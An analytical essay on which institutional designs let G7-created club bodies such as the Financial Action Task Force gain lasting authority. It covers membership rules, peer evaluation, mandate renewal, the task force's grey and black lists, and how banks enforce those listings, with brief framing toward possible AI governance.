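# Which institutional designs let small-club international bodies gain lasting authority

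## What a club body is and how its authority can be judged

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7, a group of large rich democracies, created it in 1989. It is not based on a treaty. The Bank of Mongolia's *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* puts its membership at only forty, yet more than two hundred countries and territories have committed themselves to its standards, according to its own description in Policy Commons' *Financial Action Task Force on Money Laundering*. Most of them have no seat in the plenary, where the task force makes its decisions. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, notes that non-members attend only by occasional invitation.

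Other bodies with the same founders have done less well. The G7 launched the Financial Stability Forum in 1999 to coordinate financial standards, and ten years later the G20 replaced it with a larger board. The G20 is a wider group of large economies that includes China, India, Brazil and Russia, and its leaders have met since 2008. The Global Partnership on AI, another G7 offshoot, stopped being a separate body in 2024 and now works within the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

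These histories have drawn new interest since governments began to consider international rules for AI. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of expert case studies, includes the task force and the Financial Stability Board as possible models, along with the agencies for civil aviation and nuclear energy. The company concluded that the functions of these institutions matter more than which one is chosen as a template. That is sensible, but a function such as setting standards achieves little if nobody follows the standards.

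### Clubs, universal bodies and soft law

A club body is an international body founded by a few selected states, which decide who else may join. A universal body, such as the United Nations (UN) or the International Monetary Fund (IMF), is open to all or nearly all states. In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) use the G7 and the UN as examples of restricted and open membership. Membership is one of five features that they think states choose deliberately, along with the range of issues, the centralisation of tasks, control over decisions and the flexibility of the rules.

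The word "club" also has wider senses. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye described a "club model" in a 2001 essay, reprinted in Keohane's *Power and Governance in a Partially Globalized World* (2002). In this model, ministers from one field, at first from a fairly small number of rich countries, ran that field among themselves. Trade ministers dominated the world trade agreement and finance ministers ran the IMF. Some of these arrangements were open to every state, so a universal body could be run as a club. Eleni Tsingou's *Club Governance and the Making of Global Financial Rules* (2015) applies the word to a group of individuals, the Group of Thirty, which is part think tank and part advocacy group and whose members are active in both government and private finance. The narrow sense best fits the bodies that grew out of the G7, because their founders control who joins.

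Most club bodies work through soft law, meaning agreed rules that are not legally binding. Full hard law has precise, binding obligations and a court or other third party to interpret them, and many agreements fall somewhere in between. Governments often prefer soft law because they can agree on it sooner, give up less sovereignty, and keep room to adjust when they are unsure how a rule will turn out. The organisations that write soft law can be tiny. David Singer, quoted in Helleiner and Pagliari's *The end of an era in international financial regulation* (2011), described the financial standard-setters as bodies without a treaty and often with fewer than ten staff, and doubted that such bodies could act with any independence from their members.

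### What founders gain and what they give up

Secrecy was a large part of the club model's appeal. As Keohane and Nye describe it, officials from other departments stayed out of the talks, and the public learned of an agreement only when it was complete. Ministers could therefore make package deals that outsiders found hard to take apart or even understand. Their example is the Kennedy Round, a set of trade talks that ended in 1967. The US Congress took the deal apart afterwards, and America's partners demanded a change in US practice before they would begin another round. Congress responded with the "fast-track" procedure, which limited its own power to take trade agreements apart.

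Koremenos and colleagues use game theory to make the case for small membership, which they offer as a set of conjectures for others to test. They expect restricted membership where states have strong incentives to cheat. Suppose three states make a pact and the third lacks the capacity to comply. Each time it breaks the rules, the other two must suspend cooperation with each other to punish it, so they may do better without it. Doubt about other states' intentions also favours restricted membership, since demanding entry conditions deter states that mean to cheat. NATO, for instance, requires candidates to reform their politics and armed forces before they join. Where states mainly disagree over who gets what, Koremenos and colleagues expect a larger membership, because more members make more trade-offs possible.

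Clubs of rich states also have the advantage of large markets. In the online magazine Cato Unbound (2007), the political scientist Daniel Drezner explained why the United States and the European Union took financial standards to the Financial Stability Forum after the crises of the 1990s. Both wanted stricter rules, but financial firms in developing countries faced high costs in meeting them. Rich states hold more votes at the IMF and the World Bank, but a strong habit of deciding by consensus still hindered them there. In a club, they could agree on the rules first and spread them afterwards.

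Small clubs give up, first, the consent of everyone outside them. India's commerce minister complained that only about thirty countries took part in the consultations at the World Trade Organization's 1999 meeting in Seattle, and that more than a hundred had no part in them. Keohane and Nye observe, however, that the governments of developing countries wanted to join the club and have more power inside it, not destroy it. Admitting them can answer that complaint, though it makes the club somewhat slower. It does less to satisfy the non-governmental organisations and protesters who objected to the closed meetings themselves.

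Founders also lose information and cooperation. Excluded states may evade or undermine the rules, and the club is badly placed to notice. In a study reviewed by Helleiner and Pagliari, Andrew Walter examined how Indonesia, South Korea, Malaysia and Thailand responded to the international financial standards that the G7 promoted from the mid-1990s. He found a good deal of what he called "mock" compliance, in which regulators tolerated private firms' failure to comply. The problem was worst in corporate governance, accounting and bank supervision, where compliance was expensive for firms and hard for third parties to observe.

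### Five questions to put to a club

A club body's authority is the degree to which states, firms and other organisations follow its rules and judgements, whether or not they are members. Most of it can be judged by asking five questions, though no single number measures it.

| Question | Signs of growing authority | Signs of shrinking authority |
|---|---|---|
| Who may join? | States that matter to the subject seek entry and accept conditions | Such states stay away, leave or start a rival |
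| Who checks performance? | Outside experts examine each member and publish their findings | Members grade themselves, or stop reporting |
| What follows failure? | A bad finding costs a state money, trade or standing | Nothing happens, or members spare their friends |
| Who outside adopts the rules? | Non-members put the rules into national law and apply them | Non-members sign and do nothing, or follow other rules |
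| What keeps the body alive? | Mandate, money and staff outlast a change of government | The body depends on one sponsor, or its mandate lapses |

Growth in membership is an ambiguous sign of a club's authority. U4 reports that a candidate for the task force must be "strategically important", for instance because it has a large population, a large economy or a developed banking sector. If such states ask to join, the club evidently has something they want, but the growth may mean little if the founders admit them only to quiet a complaint.

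The task force relies on mutual evaluation to check compliance, with experts from other countries reviewing one country and publishing a report. Koremenos and colleagues give a reason why such shared information matters even without any power to punish. It lets states tell deliberate breaches from excusable ones, and it damages the reputation of states that breach deliberately. Their example is the World Trade Organization, whose members typically obey its dispute rulings although it cannot enforce them.

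Penalties can come from outside the club. At the end of October 2026 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a US government agency, told American financial institutions to consider the task force's position on the countries it lists when reviewing their own policies (Newsroom America, *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List*, 2026). A bank that then turns away business from a listed country penalises that country without any government ordering it to. Market enforcement is this kind of pressure on a state from banks, investors or customers who react to a body's judgement. It tends to be more durable than a promise among governments to punish one another because, as Koremenos and colleagues state in general terms, sanctions last only if those who must apply them have their own incentive to do so.

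Adoption by outsiders is the easiest of the five to overstate. Walter found that some states sign without complying. Others comply with rules they would have adopted anyway, and Walter concluded that where the four countries he studied did comply, domestic reformers had usually driven the change. The best evidence of authority is a burdensome change that a state would not have made without the club's judgement, but such cases are hard to prove.

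Survival alone is weak evidence of authority, since a body without an end date may go on meeting simply because nobody takes the trouble to close it. The task force, however, began with a fixed-length mandate, so ministers had to take a specific decision for it to continue, according to Latest Laws. Each renewal was therefore modest evidence that ministers still wanted it.

### Four explanations of lasting authority

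Drezner argues that governments that regulate large markets set rules that others follow. In 2007 he saw two such powers, the United States and the European Union. He called a concert of great powers "a necessary and sufficient condition for effective global governance". Whether they agree depends on how much a change would cost their own industries. They disagreed on genetically modified crops, neither gave way, and the rest of the world split between the two sets of rules. When a universal body obstructs them, they go elsewhere. In his internet example, they turned to a new private body instead of the UN's telecommunications agency. If he is right, a club's internal rules hardly affect its authority.

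Ann Florini replied in Cato Unbound (2007) that Drezner had a useful point but badly overstated it, since firms, civil society groups and smaller states matter too. Helleiner and Pagliari add that the financial crisis that began in 2007 coincided with a spread of financial power beyond Drezner's two great powers, and reinforced it. Drezner faults theories of globalisation for using a constant cause to explain varying outcomes. Any account that credits the G7's wealth for the task force's success would make the same mistake, because the bodies that faded had the same wealthy founders. Drezner could reply that the founders' level of agreement varied even though their wealth did not. That explanation could be tested by checking whether a club's authority rose and fell with agreement between Washington and the Europeans, and whether states with little stake in American and European markets complied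 less.

If a club's authority depends on its design, clubs with the same founders but different rules on entry, checking and penalties should fare differently, and a club should gain followers soon after it starts publishing reviews. But states choose designs to suit what they already intend to do, so strict inspection may be a sign of committed founders rather than the cause of good behaviour. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, doubts that design reasoning explains even the choice of an informal body. Many scholars hold that states create these bodies to suit the problems they face, an account he finds "weak and incomplete".

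Legitimacy is a rival to both. Hülsse (2008), in *Even clubs can't do without legitimacy*, asks why the task force suspended its early blacklist, a public list that it used to force non-members to comply, even though the list had greatly improved compliance. Critics called the list illegitimate, and Hülsse argues that the task force gave way because coercion produces compliance only on paper, while actual compliance requires rules that people accept as rightful. The task force's later return to listing complicates his argument. In October 2026 it was still calling for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea and for extra care in dealings with Myanmar. Perhaps better procedures had made the lists acceptable, or perhaps the lists never needed to be accepted. Buchanan and Keohane's distinction between whether an institution is legitimate and whether people widely believe that it is helps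 here, because only the belief can explain why anyone obeys.

Expert persuasion is a subtler version of the same idea. Tony Porter, whose work Helleiner and Pagliari review, argues that officials who meet often in technical committees come to share an understanding of the problem and press national interests less. Tsingou, drawing on more than eighty interviews from 1998 to 2010, attributes the Group of Thirty's influence to its members' prestige and its record of policy work. Real compliance by states that face no market threat would support explanations of this kind, as would compliance that improves after a club gives outsiders a say.

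Crisis is the remaining possible source of authority. In Singer's account, regulators seek international rules when a shock threatens both the stability of their financial system and the competitiveness of their own banks. Common rules let them tighten standards at home without losing business to foreign competitors. If this is right, clubs should gain authority in bursts, and the test is whether they keep it once the fear has passed. The crisis of 2007–09 gives mixed evidence. Helleiner and Pagliari, writing in its aftermath, suggested that official international standards might weaken as countries cooperated more loosely. Tsingou, in *The Club Rules in Global Financial Governance*, found many key features of the system unchanged, partly because the policy community behind the old framework also supplied the ideas for reform.

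Comparing bodies the G7 created is useful because it holds the founders roughly constant, but the other possible causes of authority do not vary one at a time. When the Financial Stability Forum was replaced in 2009, its successor had a new charter and a wider membership, and the change came during a financial crisis. From that event alone, nobody can tell which of the three affected the body's authority.

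### Why failed clubs have to count

Researchers mostly study clubs that lasted. Helleiner and Pagliari point out that for two decades scholars of financial regulation tried to explain how international standards arose and grew stronger, and gave little attention to how they weaken. Microsoft's collection has a similar bias, since every institution in it is still operating. Even if all the surviving clubs published reviews of their members, that would not be evidence that reviews help unless someone also counted the defunct clubs that published them. Koremenos and colleagues concede in a footnote that many attempts at institutional design fail because states misjudge their circumstances or make mistakes. Testing a theory only on institutions that still exist leaves out most of those failures.

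Failures are also harder to identify, because a club that has lost its influence may keep its name, website and annual meeting for years. Absorption is harder still to classify. A larger organisation may take over a club because the work has become too important for a few states to run alone, or because the members no longer want to pay for it, and the press release will probably be similar in both cases. A better guide is whether compliance with the club's rules among states and firms rose or fell after the merger.

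## The Financial Action Task Force: from sixteen members to a worldwide network

The Financial Action Task Force is the clearest example of a G7-created body that survived, although its founders gave it a narrow job and a limited life. In the 1980s, drug traffickers moved their profits through ordinary banks. The United Nations estimated the proceeds of the drug trade at $300 billion for 1987. Many countries had no laws against money laundering, and investigators often lost track of the money once it crossed a border.

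At their Paris summit in July 1989, the G7 leaders set up a task force to study how money launderers worked, review what governments had already done and propose further measures. FATF's *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), an official thirtieth-anniversary history, counts sixteen founding members. The G7 countries and the European Commission had taken part in the summit. The G7 brought in the other eight (Australia, Austria, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland) for their experience and because the problem particularly concerned them. Luxembourg and Switzerland were important banking centres, so leaving them out would have created an obvious gap in the rules.

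Within a year the sixteen members had agreed on the Forty Recommendations, a list of legal and practical measures for detecting, preventing and punishing money laundering. States were to make laundering a crime and cooperate across borders. Members have rewritten the list several times since. In 1996 they required banks to report suspicious transactions, and in 2003 they added strong rules on identifying the real owners of companies and trusts.

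### How members check one another

The task force began checking its own members in 1991, at first by having each government report on itself. That September, France, Sweden and the United Kingdom volunteered for the first mutual evaluations. By 1993 nearly all members had made laundering drug money a crime, which the official history credits to the standards and the pressure of peer review. Some of this would probably have happened anyway. In 1994 nineteen members, a majority, already required banks to report suspicious transactions, two years before the task force demanded it.

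A mutual evaluation now takes well over a year. The steps and timings described here come from the April 2022 version of the procedures for the fifth round of evaluations (FATF, 2022), which the task force has since amended. The plenary first decides the order of countries, mainly by the date of their last report. At least seven months before the visit, the task force's president confirms a team of usually five or six assessors, most of them from member governments. The team must include a lawyer, a financial expert and someone from law enforcement. All assessors take a training course, sign a confidentiality agreement and disclose conflicts of interest. The country must prove that it has the required laws and that they work.

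The assessors send the country an outline of their initial findings two months before they arrive. The visit lasts about thirteen to sixteen working days. They spend nine or ten of these meeting with the authorities and private firms, and they can ask to see the firms without officials in the room. Before they leave, they give the government a written summary of their main findings.

At least twenty-seven weeks then pass before the plenary discusses the report. The assessors have six weeks to write a first draft with provisional ratings, the country has four weeks to comment, and the assessors have another four to revise. Reviewers from countries other than the assessors' own then compare the second draft with the standards and with earlier reports, and can criticise it but not change it. The assessors and the country meet face to face to settle what they can, and six weeks before the plenary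 the draft goes to every member, regional affiliate and observer. A working group cuts the remaining disputes, usually to five, and the plenary spends three or four hours on them.

U4 explains that members can overrule the assessors only by consensus, and that the country under review does not count towards it. A government that wants a harsh finding changed must therefore win over every other member. After adoption, countries across the whole network can still challenge the report's quality or consistency before it is published. For example, the plenary adopted reports on Canada and Türkiye in June 2026, and FATF (2026) scheduled them for publication in September or October, after this check.

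In the third round, in the early 2000s, assessors found that many countries had copied the Recommendations into national law but done little to apply them. Some supervisors did not check whether banks were identifying the owners of accounts or reporting suspicious transactions. The task force responded in 2013 with a method that rates countries separately on technical compliance, meaning whether they have the laws and institutions the Recommendations require, and on effectiveness. Assessors judge effectiveness against eleven "immediate outcomes", such as whether the authorities make good use of financial intelligence and cooperate with other countries.

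The fifth round keeps both ratings and adds a deadline for improvement. Each country receives a roadmap of the most important actions it must take within three years to make its system work better, and the task force's president sends a copy to the responsible minister. FATF dates the start of the round to 2024, and members planned for it to last six years, according to Politicsweb's *Outcomes FATF Plenary, 22-24 February 2023* (2023). Belgium and Malaysia went first (FATF, 2025), and their reports came out in December 2025 (FATF, 2026). No country has yet reached the end of its three years, so it is too early to tell whether the deadline works.

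By April 2019, assessors had rated seventy-five countries on effectiveness. On preventing the misuse of companies and trusts, 44% had a low rating, 46% a moderate one, and none the highest. Governments were evidently willing to give their peers bad marks, which suggests that the checking was honest. The ratings also mean that members had written a rule on company ownership that none of them could fully satisfy.

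### Forty full members and nine affiliates

The task force has admitted full members slowly, while regional affiliates have brought in nearly everyone else. The table uses the accession dates in the official history and adds the two later entrants from FATF's current list of member countries.

| Plenary year | New members | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1989–90 | The sixteen founders | 16 |
| 1990–91 | Denmark, Finland, Greece, Hong Kong, Ireland, New Zealand, Norway, Portugal, Turkey, Gulf Co-operation Council | 26 |
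| 1991–92 | Iceland, Singapore | 28 |
| 1999–2000 | Argentina, Brazil, Mexico | 31 |
| 2002–03 | Russia, South Africa | 33 |
| 2006–07 | China | 34 |
| 2009–10 | India, South Korea | 36 |
| 2015–16 | Malaysia | 37 |
| 2018–19 | Israel | 38 |
| After April 2019 | Indonesia, Saudi Arabia | 40 |

As of 2026, the task force's members are thirty-eight countries and territories and two organisations, the European Commission and the Gulf Co-operation Council. Russia is still counted, though its membership is suspended. The task force added twelve members within about three years of its founding, then took more than three decades to add the next twelve. All of the later twelve except Malaysia and Israel belong to the G20.

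Candidates have to reform before they become members. According to the Congressional Research Service (2012), the conditions for membership included being strategically important, making a political commitment to carry out all the Recommendations within three years, being an active member of the regional affiliate, and already treating laundering the proceeds of serious crime as an offence. A minister first makes the commitment in writing. The task force's president and other senior figures then visit to test it with ministers and members of parliament, according to FATF's description of the first step. If the visit report is good, the plenary may admit the candidate as an observer, and the candidate then has to do well enough in a mutual evaluation to become a member. The founders did not have to pass these tests, because they wrote the rules themselves and began evaluating one another only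 afterwards.

A state may rewrite its laws to join the task force, as Israel did. Israel and Russia were both on the task force's first blacklist in 2000. Russia became a member in June 2003, after its evaluation, but Israel had to wait until December 2018. Shlomit Wagman, who led Israel's delegation, called membership a clear national priority and described an extensive revision of Israeli law under the task force's monitoring. She was writing for the task force's own anniversary volume, so a favorable tone is to be expected.

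States outside the membership take part through the affiliates. The first dates from 1993, and there are now nine, including the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering, the Eurasian Group and MONEYVAL, a Council of Europe committee. The affiliates evaluate their own members. They first used their own procedures, but by 2004 all had agreed to use the task force's method. A state in West Africa or the Caribbean therefore faces much the same examination as Germany. After the task force reviewed counter-terrorism laws in nearly 200 jurisdictions in 2015–16, ninety-six of them passed new legislation. That is an impressive number for a body without legal powers, though it is little evidence of how the laws are used.

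Defenders of the two tiers usually say that they keep decisions manageable. The plenary decides by consensus, so every full member in effect has a veto. U4 reports an argument by Stephenson (2021) that equal votes for all jurisdictions could water down the standards. The early record is consistent with this defence, since sixteen members agreed the first Recommendations within a year, and about thirty agreed new ones on terrorist financing within months of the September 2001 attacks. But the attacks would have hurried any group of governments, and there is no way to test whether two hundred governments with vetoes would have been slower. The meetings are also large. By 2019 a plenary week involved some 700 officials and an average of 180 papers. The two tiers probably do make technical standards easier to write, because fewer governments can block a decision. But even a few dozen vetoes can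 stop a politically divisive decision, as Ukraine has found in its campaign against Russia at the FATF.

Poorer countries object that they must follow rules they did not write. Affiliates may attend even the closed sessions of the plenary and join its working groups, but they do not take part in the final decision. They also commit to endorsing the Recommendations and other policy "as determined by the FATF". South Africa is the only African country with full membership. Ghoshray (2015), whom U4 cites, argues that rich countries' stronger negotiating position has tilted the Recommendations towards the conditions of the developed world. The UN's Office of the Special Adviser on Africa adds that some governments rushed laws through under pressure and threats of sanctions, then retreated because they lacked money, expertise or political will.

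The task force's own results give the complaint some support. Its president, Marshall Billingslea, told ministers in April 2019 that weaknesses in carrying out the standards were more pronounced outside the full membership (FATF 2019). Outsiders may feel little ownership of the rules, or they may lack trained staff. The admission process could also explain the gap, because the task force has refused full membership to states that could not pass an evaluation. The gap alone does not show which explanation is right.

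The task force has responded by giving non-members more ways to take part. Kenya, Nigeria and Jamaica have attended as guests in their own right. In June 2026 the president began meeting the chairs of the regional affiliates in a new Global Strategy Group, and a network of central banks and regulators from eighty-three developing economies became an observer. These arrangements are all consultative, and none gives a non-member a veto.

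### A temporary mandate that ministers kept renewing

For three decades the task force worked under fixed-term mandates, which ministers renewed each time. Its scope widened to include terrorist financing after September 2001 and the financing of weapons of mass destruction in 2012. Each addition gave governments a new reason to keep the task force going, well after it had completed its original task of examining drug money. The additions also suited its existing tools, since the same bank records, suspicious transaction reports and evaluations could serve all three purposes.

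On 12 April 2019, ministers made the mandate open-ended. FATF (2019) explained that the threats were lasting and called for sustained political commitment. Billingslea had proposed that ministers meet every four years, but they settled on every two, starting in 2022. They last met in Washington in April 2026, and FATF's *Ministerial Declaration of the Financial Action Task Force* (2026) gives 2028 for the next meeting. These meetings test support less severely than the old renewals did, because the task force would continue even if ministers agreed on nothing.

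Paragraph 48 of FATF's fifteen-page *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019) reads, "This Mandate is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations." The Council of the European Union's *Ministerial Declaration of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* (2026), which records approval for the European Commission to sign that year's declaration, likewise classes the declaration as "a non-binding instrument".

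Funding and staffing are more solid. Each member pays an equal base fee plus an amount based on the size of its economy, following the OECD's formula, so no single sponsor can close the body by withdrawing. The OECD supplies the secretariat and houses it at its Paris headquarters, which lets the task force employ people without being a treaty organisation. Its full-time staff grew from three at the start to about fifty by 2019, and members lend it others.

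This staff's independence is open to doubt. The mandate requires the president to serve only the task force while in office and makes the secretariat answerable to the president. But David Lewis, formerly the task force's top official, complained after leaving that he had been "constantly" under pressure to fill posts with candidates from member governments instead of the winners of open competitions. According to U4, which reports his remarks, he also disliked the informal way members chose presidents.

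### Endorsement by the IMF, the World Bank and the Security Council

Universal bodies have spread the task force's standards further than it could have alone. The IMF and the World Bank drew closer to it when it took on terrorist financing, and by 2004 both were using its method in their own assessments. They now count its Recommendations among twelve key standards for sound financial systems. Every joint IMF–World Bank review of a country's financial sector is supposed to cover money laundering. If the task force or an affiliate has evaluated the country recently, the reviewers can adopt the main findings. The IMF and the World Bank can also issue the executive summary of a mutual evaluation as their own report on a country's observance of standards, with almost the same text and a note that the views are not necessarily those of their boards or staff. The government then sees the club's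 judgement repeated under the name of an organisation it belongs to.

The UN Security Council has also backed the standards. Resolution 1617, adopted in July 2005 as part of the Council's sanctions against Al-Qaida and the Taliban, "strongly urges" all member states to implement the Recommendations. The task force describes Resolution 2462, of March 2019, as "urging" all countries to do the same. The Council normally uses the word "decides" when it means to bind states, so neither passage makes the Recommendations as a whole legally binding.

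Resolution 2462 went further on one point. It requires states to make financing terrorism a crime even where nobody can link the money to a particular attack, a rule the task force already had. According to FATF's anniversary history, this was the first time the Council had put an existing task force standard into international law. Billingslea credited French leadership for it.

These endorsements are weaker evidence of independent support than they seem. Rich states have the most votes at the IMF and the World Bank, and three G7 countries hold permanent seats on the Security Council. By 2019 the other two permanent members, China and Russia, had joined the task force as well, so every government with a veto on the Council also had one in the task force. Resolution 1617 is somewhat stronger evidence, because in 2005 China was still outside the task force and could have blocked the resolution.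 The Council also influences the task force, which assesses how well countries carry out the Council's financial sanctions and in June 2026 rewrote Recommendation 6 to include the Council's exemption for humanitarian aid.

### Russia's suspension

On 24 February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the task force suspended Russia. Its president at the time, Raja Kumar, told a news conference that it had never suspended a member before (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Financial crime watchdog FATF suspends Russia's membership over war in Ukraine*, 2023). The mandate has no procedure for suspension and leaves membership to the plenary, which decides by consensus. The task force did not disclose how members had divided or how those with close ties to Moscow had come to accept the decision.

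The task force suspended Russia on political grounds. In a statement reissued a year later (FATF 2024), it called the war a gross violation of members' commitment to international cooperation and mutual respect. It also expressed concern about reports of Russian arms trade with countries under UN sanctions, and about malicious cyber-activity from Russia. It did not accuse Russia of failing a mutual evaluation. Russia had done well in its last one, in 2019, and a deputy governor of its central bank still describes it as one of the five best.

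Suspension bars Russia from meetings and documents, according to Dawn's *FATF suspends Russia's membership over Ukraine war*. But Russia must still pay its contributions and carry out the standards, and it keeps its full rights in the Eurasian Group, the affiliate for its region.

Ukraine has repeatedly asked the task force to blacklist Russia, which would hurt Russia far more than suspension. At the October 2024 plenary, countries including China, India, Saudi Arabia and South Africa rejected the proposal, according to a Reuters report cited by AML Intelligence, although one source said it had been postponed to gather more evidence. These four countries joined between 2003 and 2019, and the founders gave them the power to block proposals by admitting them. In February 2025 Elisa de Anda, then president, defended the distinction, saying that suspension "is different than any process of greylisting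 or blacklisting" (AML Intelligence, 2025).

The plenary reviews Russia's suspension at each of its meetings. It left Russia's status unchanged in October 2026, according to *Банк России готовится к комиссии ФАТФ в 2028 году* (2026), a report by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ on a parliamentary hearing held on 24 November. At the hearing Olga Polyakova, the central bank's deputy governor, said there had been fourteen attempts to have Russia listed, which she called politicised and blamed on Ukraine. She also said the bank was preparing for an evaluation in 2028 and took it very seriously, because Russia's trade with friendly countries depended on it.

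## The Financial Action Task Force's lists: enforcement without legal powers

The Financial Action Task Force cannot fine a government or take it to court. The worst it can do to a country outside its membership is to name that country on a public list. It has done this under two systems, one that ran from 2000 to 2006 and another that has existed in its present form since about 2010.

### The first blacklist

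The task force had no list for its first eleven years. Members had considered blacklists early on but chose peer review and persuasion instead. Peer review covered only those who had agreed to it, so offshore centres that had never accepted the Forty Recommendations could keep taking money that members' banks turned away.

In 2000 the task force began to examine jurisdictions against twenty-five criteria of its own. That June it named fifteen "non-cooperative countries and territories", including the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Israel, Liechtenstein, Panama, the Philippines and Russia. In all, it examined forty-seven jurisdictions and named twenty-three. It asked banks to take special care with business from them, and it called for further countermeasures against Nauru, Ukraine and Myanmar.

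Most of the places the Task Force named changed their laws. The Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama came off the list within a year. One official told the political scientist Jason Sharman that the prospect of a listing concentrated policymakers' minds like "a gun to the head". Nauru also gave way, reluctantly, but its case is less clear evidence of the list's effect because the United States had imposed its own penalties on Nauru, which most listed places never faced.

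The list became a problem when the task force wanted the IMF and the World Bank to assess countries against its standards, which would extend those standards to nearly every state. Many members of those organisations disliked a process in which a few dozen governments judged outsiders against rules the outsiders had no part in writing. In 2002 the IMF and the World Bank agreed to a trial year of assessments, and the task force agreed not to start a new round of listings during that year. It never started another round, but places already on the list stayed there until they had reformed. Myanmar, the last of them, came off in October 2006.

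Hülsse argues that threats had won only compliance on paper and that the task force needed legitimacy. The bargain of 2002 fits this argument fairly well. The IMF and the World Bank could give the task force legitimacy, which it could not get by threats, and in return they wanted it to end a practice that much of their membership thought unfair.

Other facts fit less well with the idea that the task force had decided its list was self-defeating. It could have cleared the list in 2002, but it kept some countries on for four more years, until their laws changed. By 2008 it was again publicly warning about individual countries, including Iran. More likely, outsiders' objections mattered because the IMF and the World Bank gave those outsiders some leverage, which limited how the task force could list countries but did not make it stop listing them. The design of the present lists supports this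 explanation, since it answers several of the old complaints and keeps the threat.

### How a country gets on the present lists and off them

In April 2009 the G20 leaders asked the task force to reinvigorate its reviews of countries, and the first lists in their present form appeared in February 2010. Brazil, China, Russia and South Africa had joined the task force by then, so several large states that might have objected from outside had a say in the new process.

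The grey list names countries that have weaknesses and have promised to fix them. The blacklist names those against which the task force asks others to take special care or countermeasures. A country usually reaches either one through its mutual evaluation. The FATF (2022) procedures, which the task force amended again in June 2026, turn bad ratings into a referral automatically. In the October 2024 version, any one of these results is enough:

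- fifteen or more of the forty Recommendations with one of the two worst grades for technical compliance;
- the same grades on three or more of six core Recommendations, which cover the crimes of laundering and terrorist financing, sanctions on terrorists, customer checks, record keeping and reports of suspicious transactions;
- low effectiveness on six or more of the eleven immediate outcomes;
- low or moderate effectiveness on nine or more outcomes, with at least two of them low.

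Any member or regional affiliate can also nominate a country for review if it has "direct and specific knowledge" of serious problems. A country also comes under review if it belongs to no affiliate or delays publication of its evaluation.

The task force then concentrates on the countries that could do the most damage. According to FATF, it prioritizes its own members, high-income countries with more than two banks, and countries with more than $10 billion in broad money, which is roughly cash plus bank deposits. Regional affiliates follow the progress of the rest, though the task force can still choose to prioritize one of them.

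A country that passes this filter has a year of observation to fix its problems. If it does not fix enough of them, a joint group of reviewers for its region can propose that it go on the grey list. According to Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority (2025), the group then drafts an action plan in consultation with the country, a senior political figure commits to it by a deadline, and the country is listed. The country reports regularly to the joint group until an on-site visit confirms its progress and the plenary agrees by consensus to remove it from the list.

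Once the joint group has agreed on a proposal, the plenary can change it only by consensus, so a single ally cannot veto it at the last moment to save a government. If the joint group is split and neither the review committee nor the plenary can settle the matter, the country stays on or off the list as before. An ally can therefore still protect a country, but it has to object from the start.

Monaco, a recent example, committed to its action plan in June 2024. According to FATF (2026), it then gave its financial intelligence unit and investigating judges more resources, imposed heavier penalties for breaking company ownership rules, and seized more suspect property. In June 2026 the plenary judged the plan substantially complete and ordered an on-site visit. It removed Monaco from the list on 30 October, twenty-eight months after the commitment. The same process took Côte d'Ivoire two years,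 Bulgaria three and the Democratic Republic of the Congo four.

Others stay much longer. Haiti has been on the grey list since June 2021 and Cameroon since June 2023, and both have missed every deadline, but the task force only encourages them to continue. It has been harsher with Vietnam, expressing "significant concern" in October about the pace of reform. Ghosh and Strohecker (2026), in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, described Vietnam as on notice. If Vietnam does not make tangible improvements by the next plenary, the task force will consider its next steps. These can include moving a country from the grey list to the blacklist, as happened to Myanmar in October 2022.

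FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) named twenty-two places in June. *International cooperation* (2026), from Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, reports that FATF removed four and added none in October, leaving eighteen.

| List | Who is on it after October 2026 | What the task force asks of other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklist, countermeasures | Iran, North Korea | Restrict Iranian banks' branches and offices; end correspondent relationships with North Korean banks, close their branches and limit business with North Koreans |
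| Blacklist, special care only | Myanmar | Make extra checks in proportion to the risk |
| Grey list | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen | Take the findings into account when judging risk; no extra checks required |

### From a published name to a new law

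The bottom row of the table is odd because FATF asks for so little. It even says that its standards do not envisage cutting off whole classes of customers, and that countries should not disrupt remittances or aid. If a grey listing hurts a country, the harm comes from market enforcement by banks and investors.

National regulators are the first to pass the list on, as in the American notice to banks. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026) encourages firms to weigh the grey list in their risk assessments, though it acknowledges that the task force does not call for extra checks. Regulators can go further for the blacklist. FIAU's *FATF Public Statements* (2026), a notice from Malta's anti-money-laundering agency, tells firms to apply the enhanced checks in a named Maltese regulation. The list of a club with no legal powers thus takes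 effect through a law under which a bank can lose its licence or face a large fine.

Banks then change how they treat customers from the listed country. Many keep a table of country risk scores in their compliance software and update it when the task force publishes its decisions, according to *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank. Under the new score, a bank may ask customers more questions, monitor payments more closely or lower its limits on business.

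The most painful response affects correspondent accounts, which banks hold with larger banks abroad. A bank in Nepal normally uses one to pay a foreign supplier in dollars. After a listing, the larger bank may raise its charges, or decide that a small account is no longer worth the extra checks and close it. Importers then pay more, as do families who receive money from relatives abroad.

Domestic banks now have a reason to want reforms they might otherwise have resisted as a burden. In Thailand and the Philippines, industry groups joined officials in pressing for new laws because they feared the lists. Bankers also have easier access to a finance minister than foreign assessors do. Finally, the government passes the law to protect its banks' access to the international financial system.

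This arrangement depends on firms that handle nearly every cross-border transaction and fear their own regulators, and it is not obvious who would fill that role for AI.

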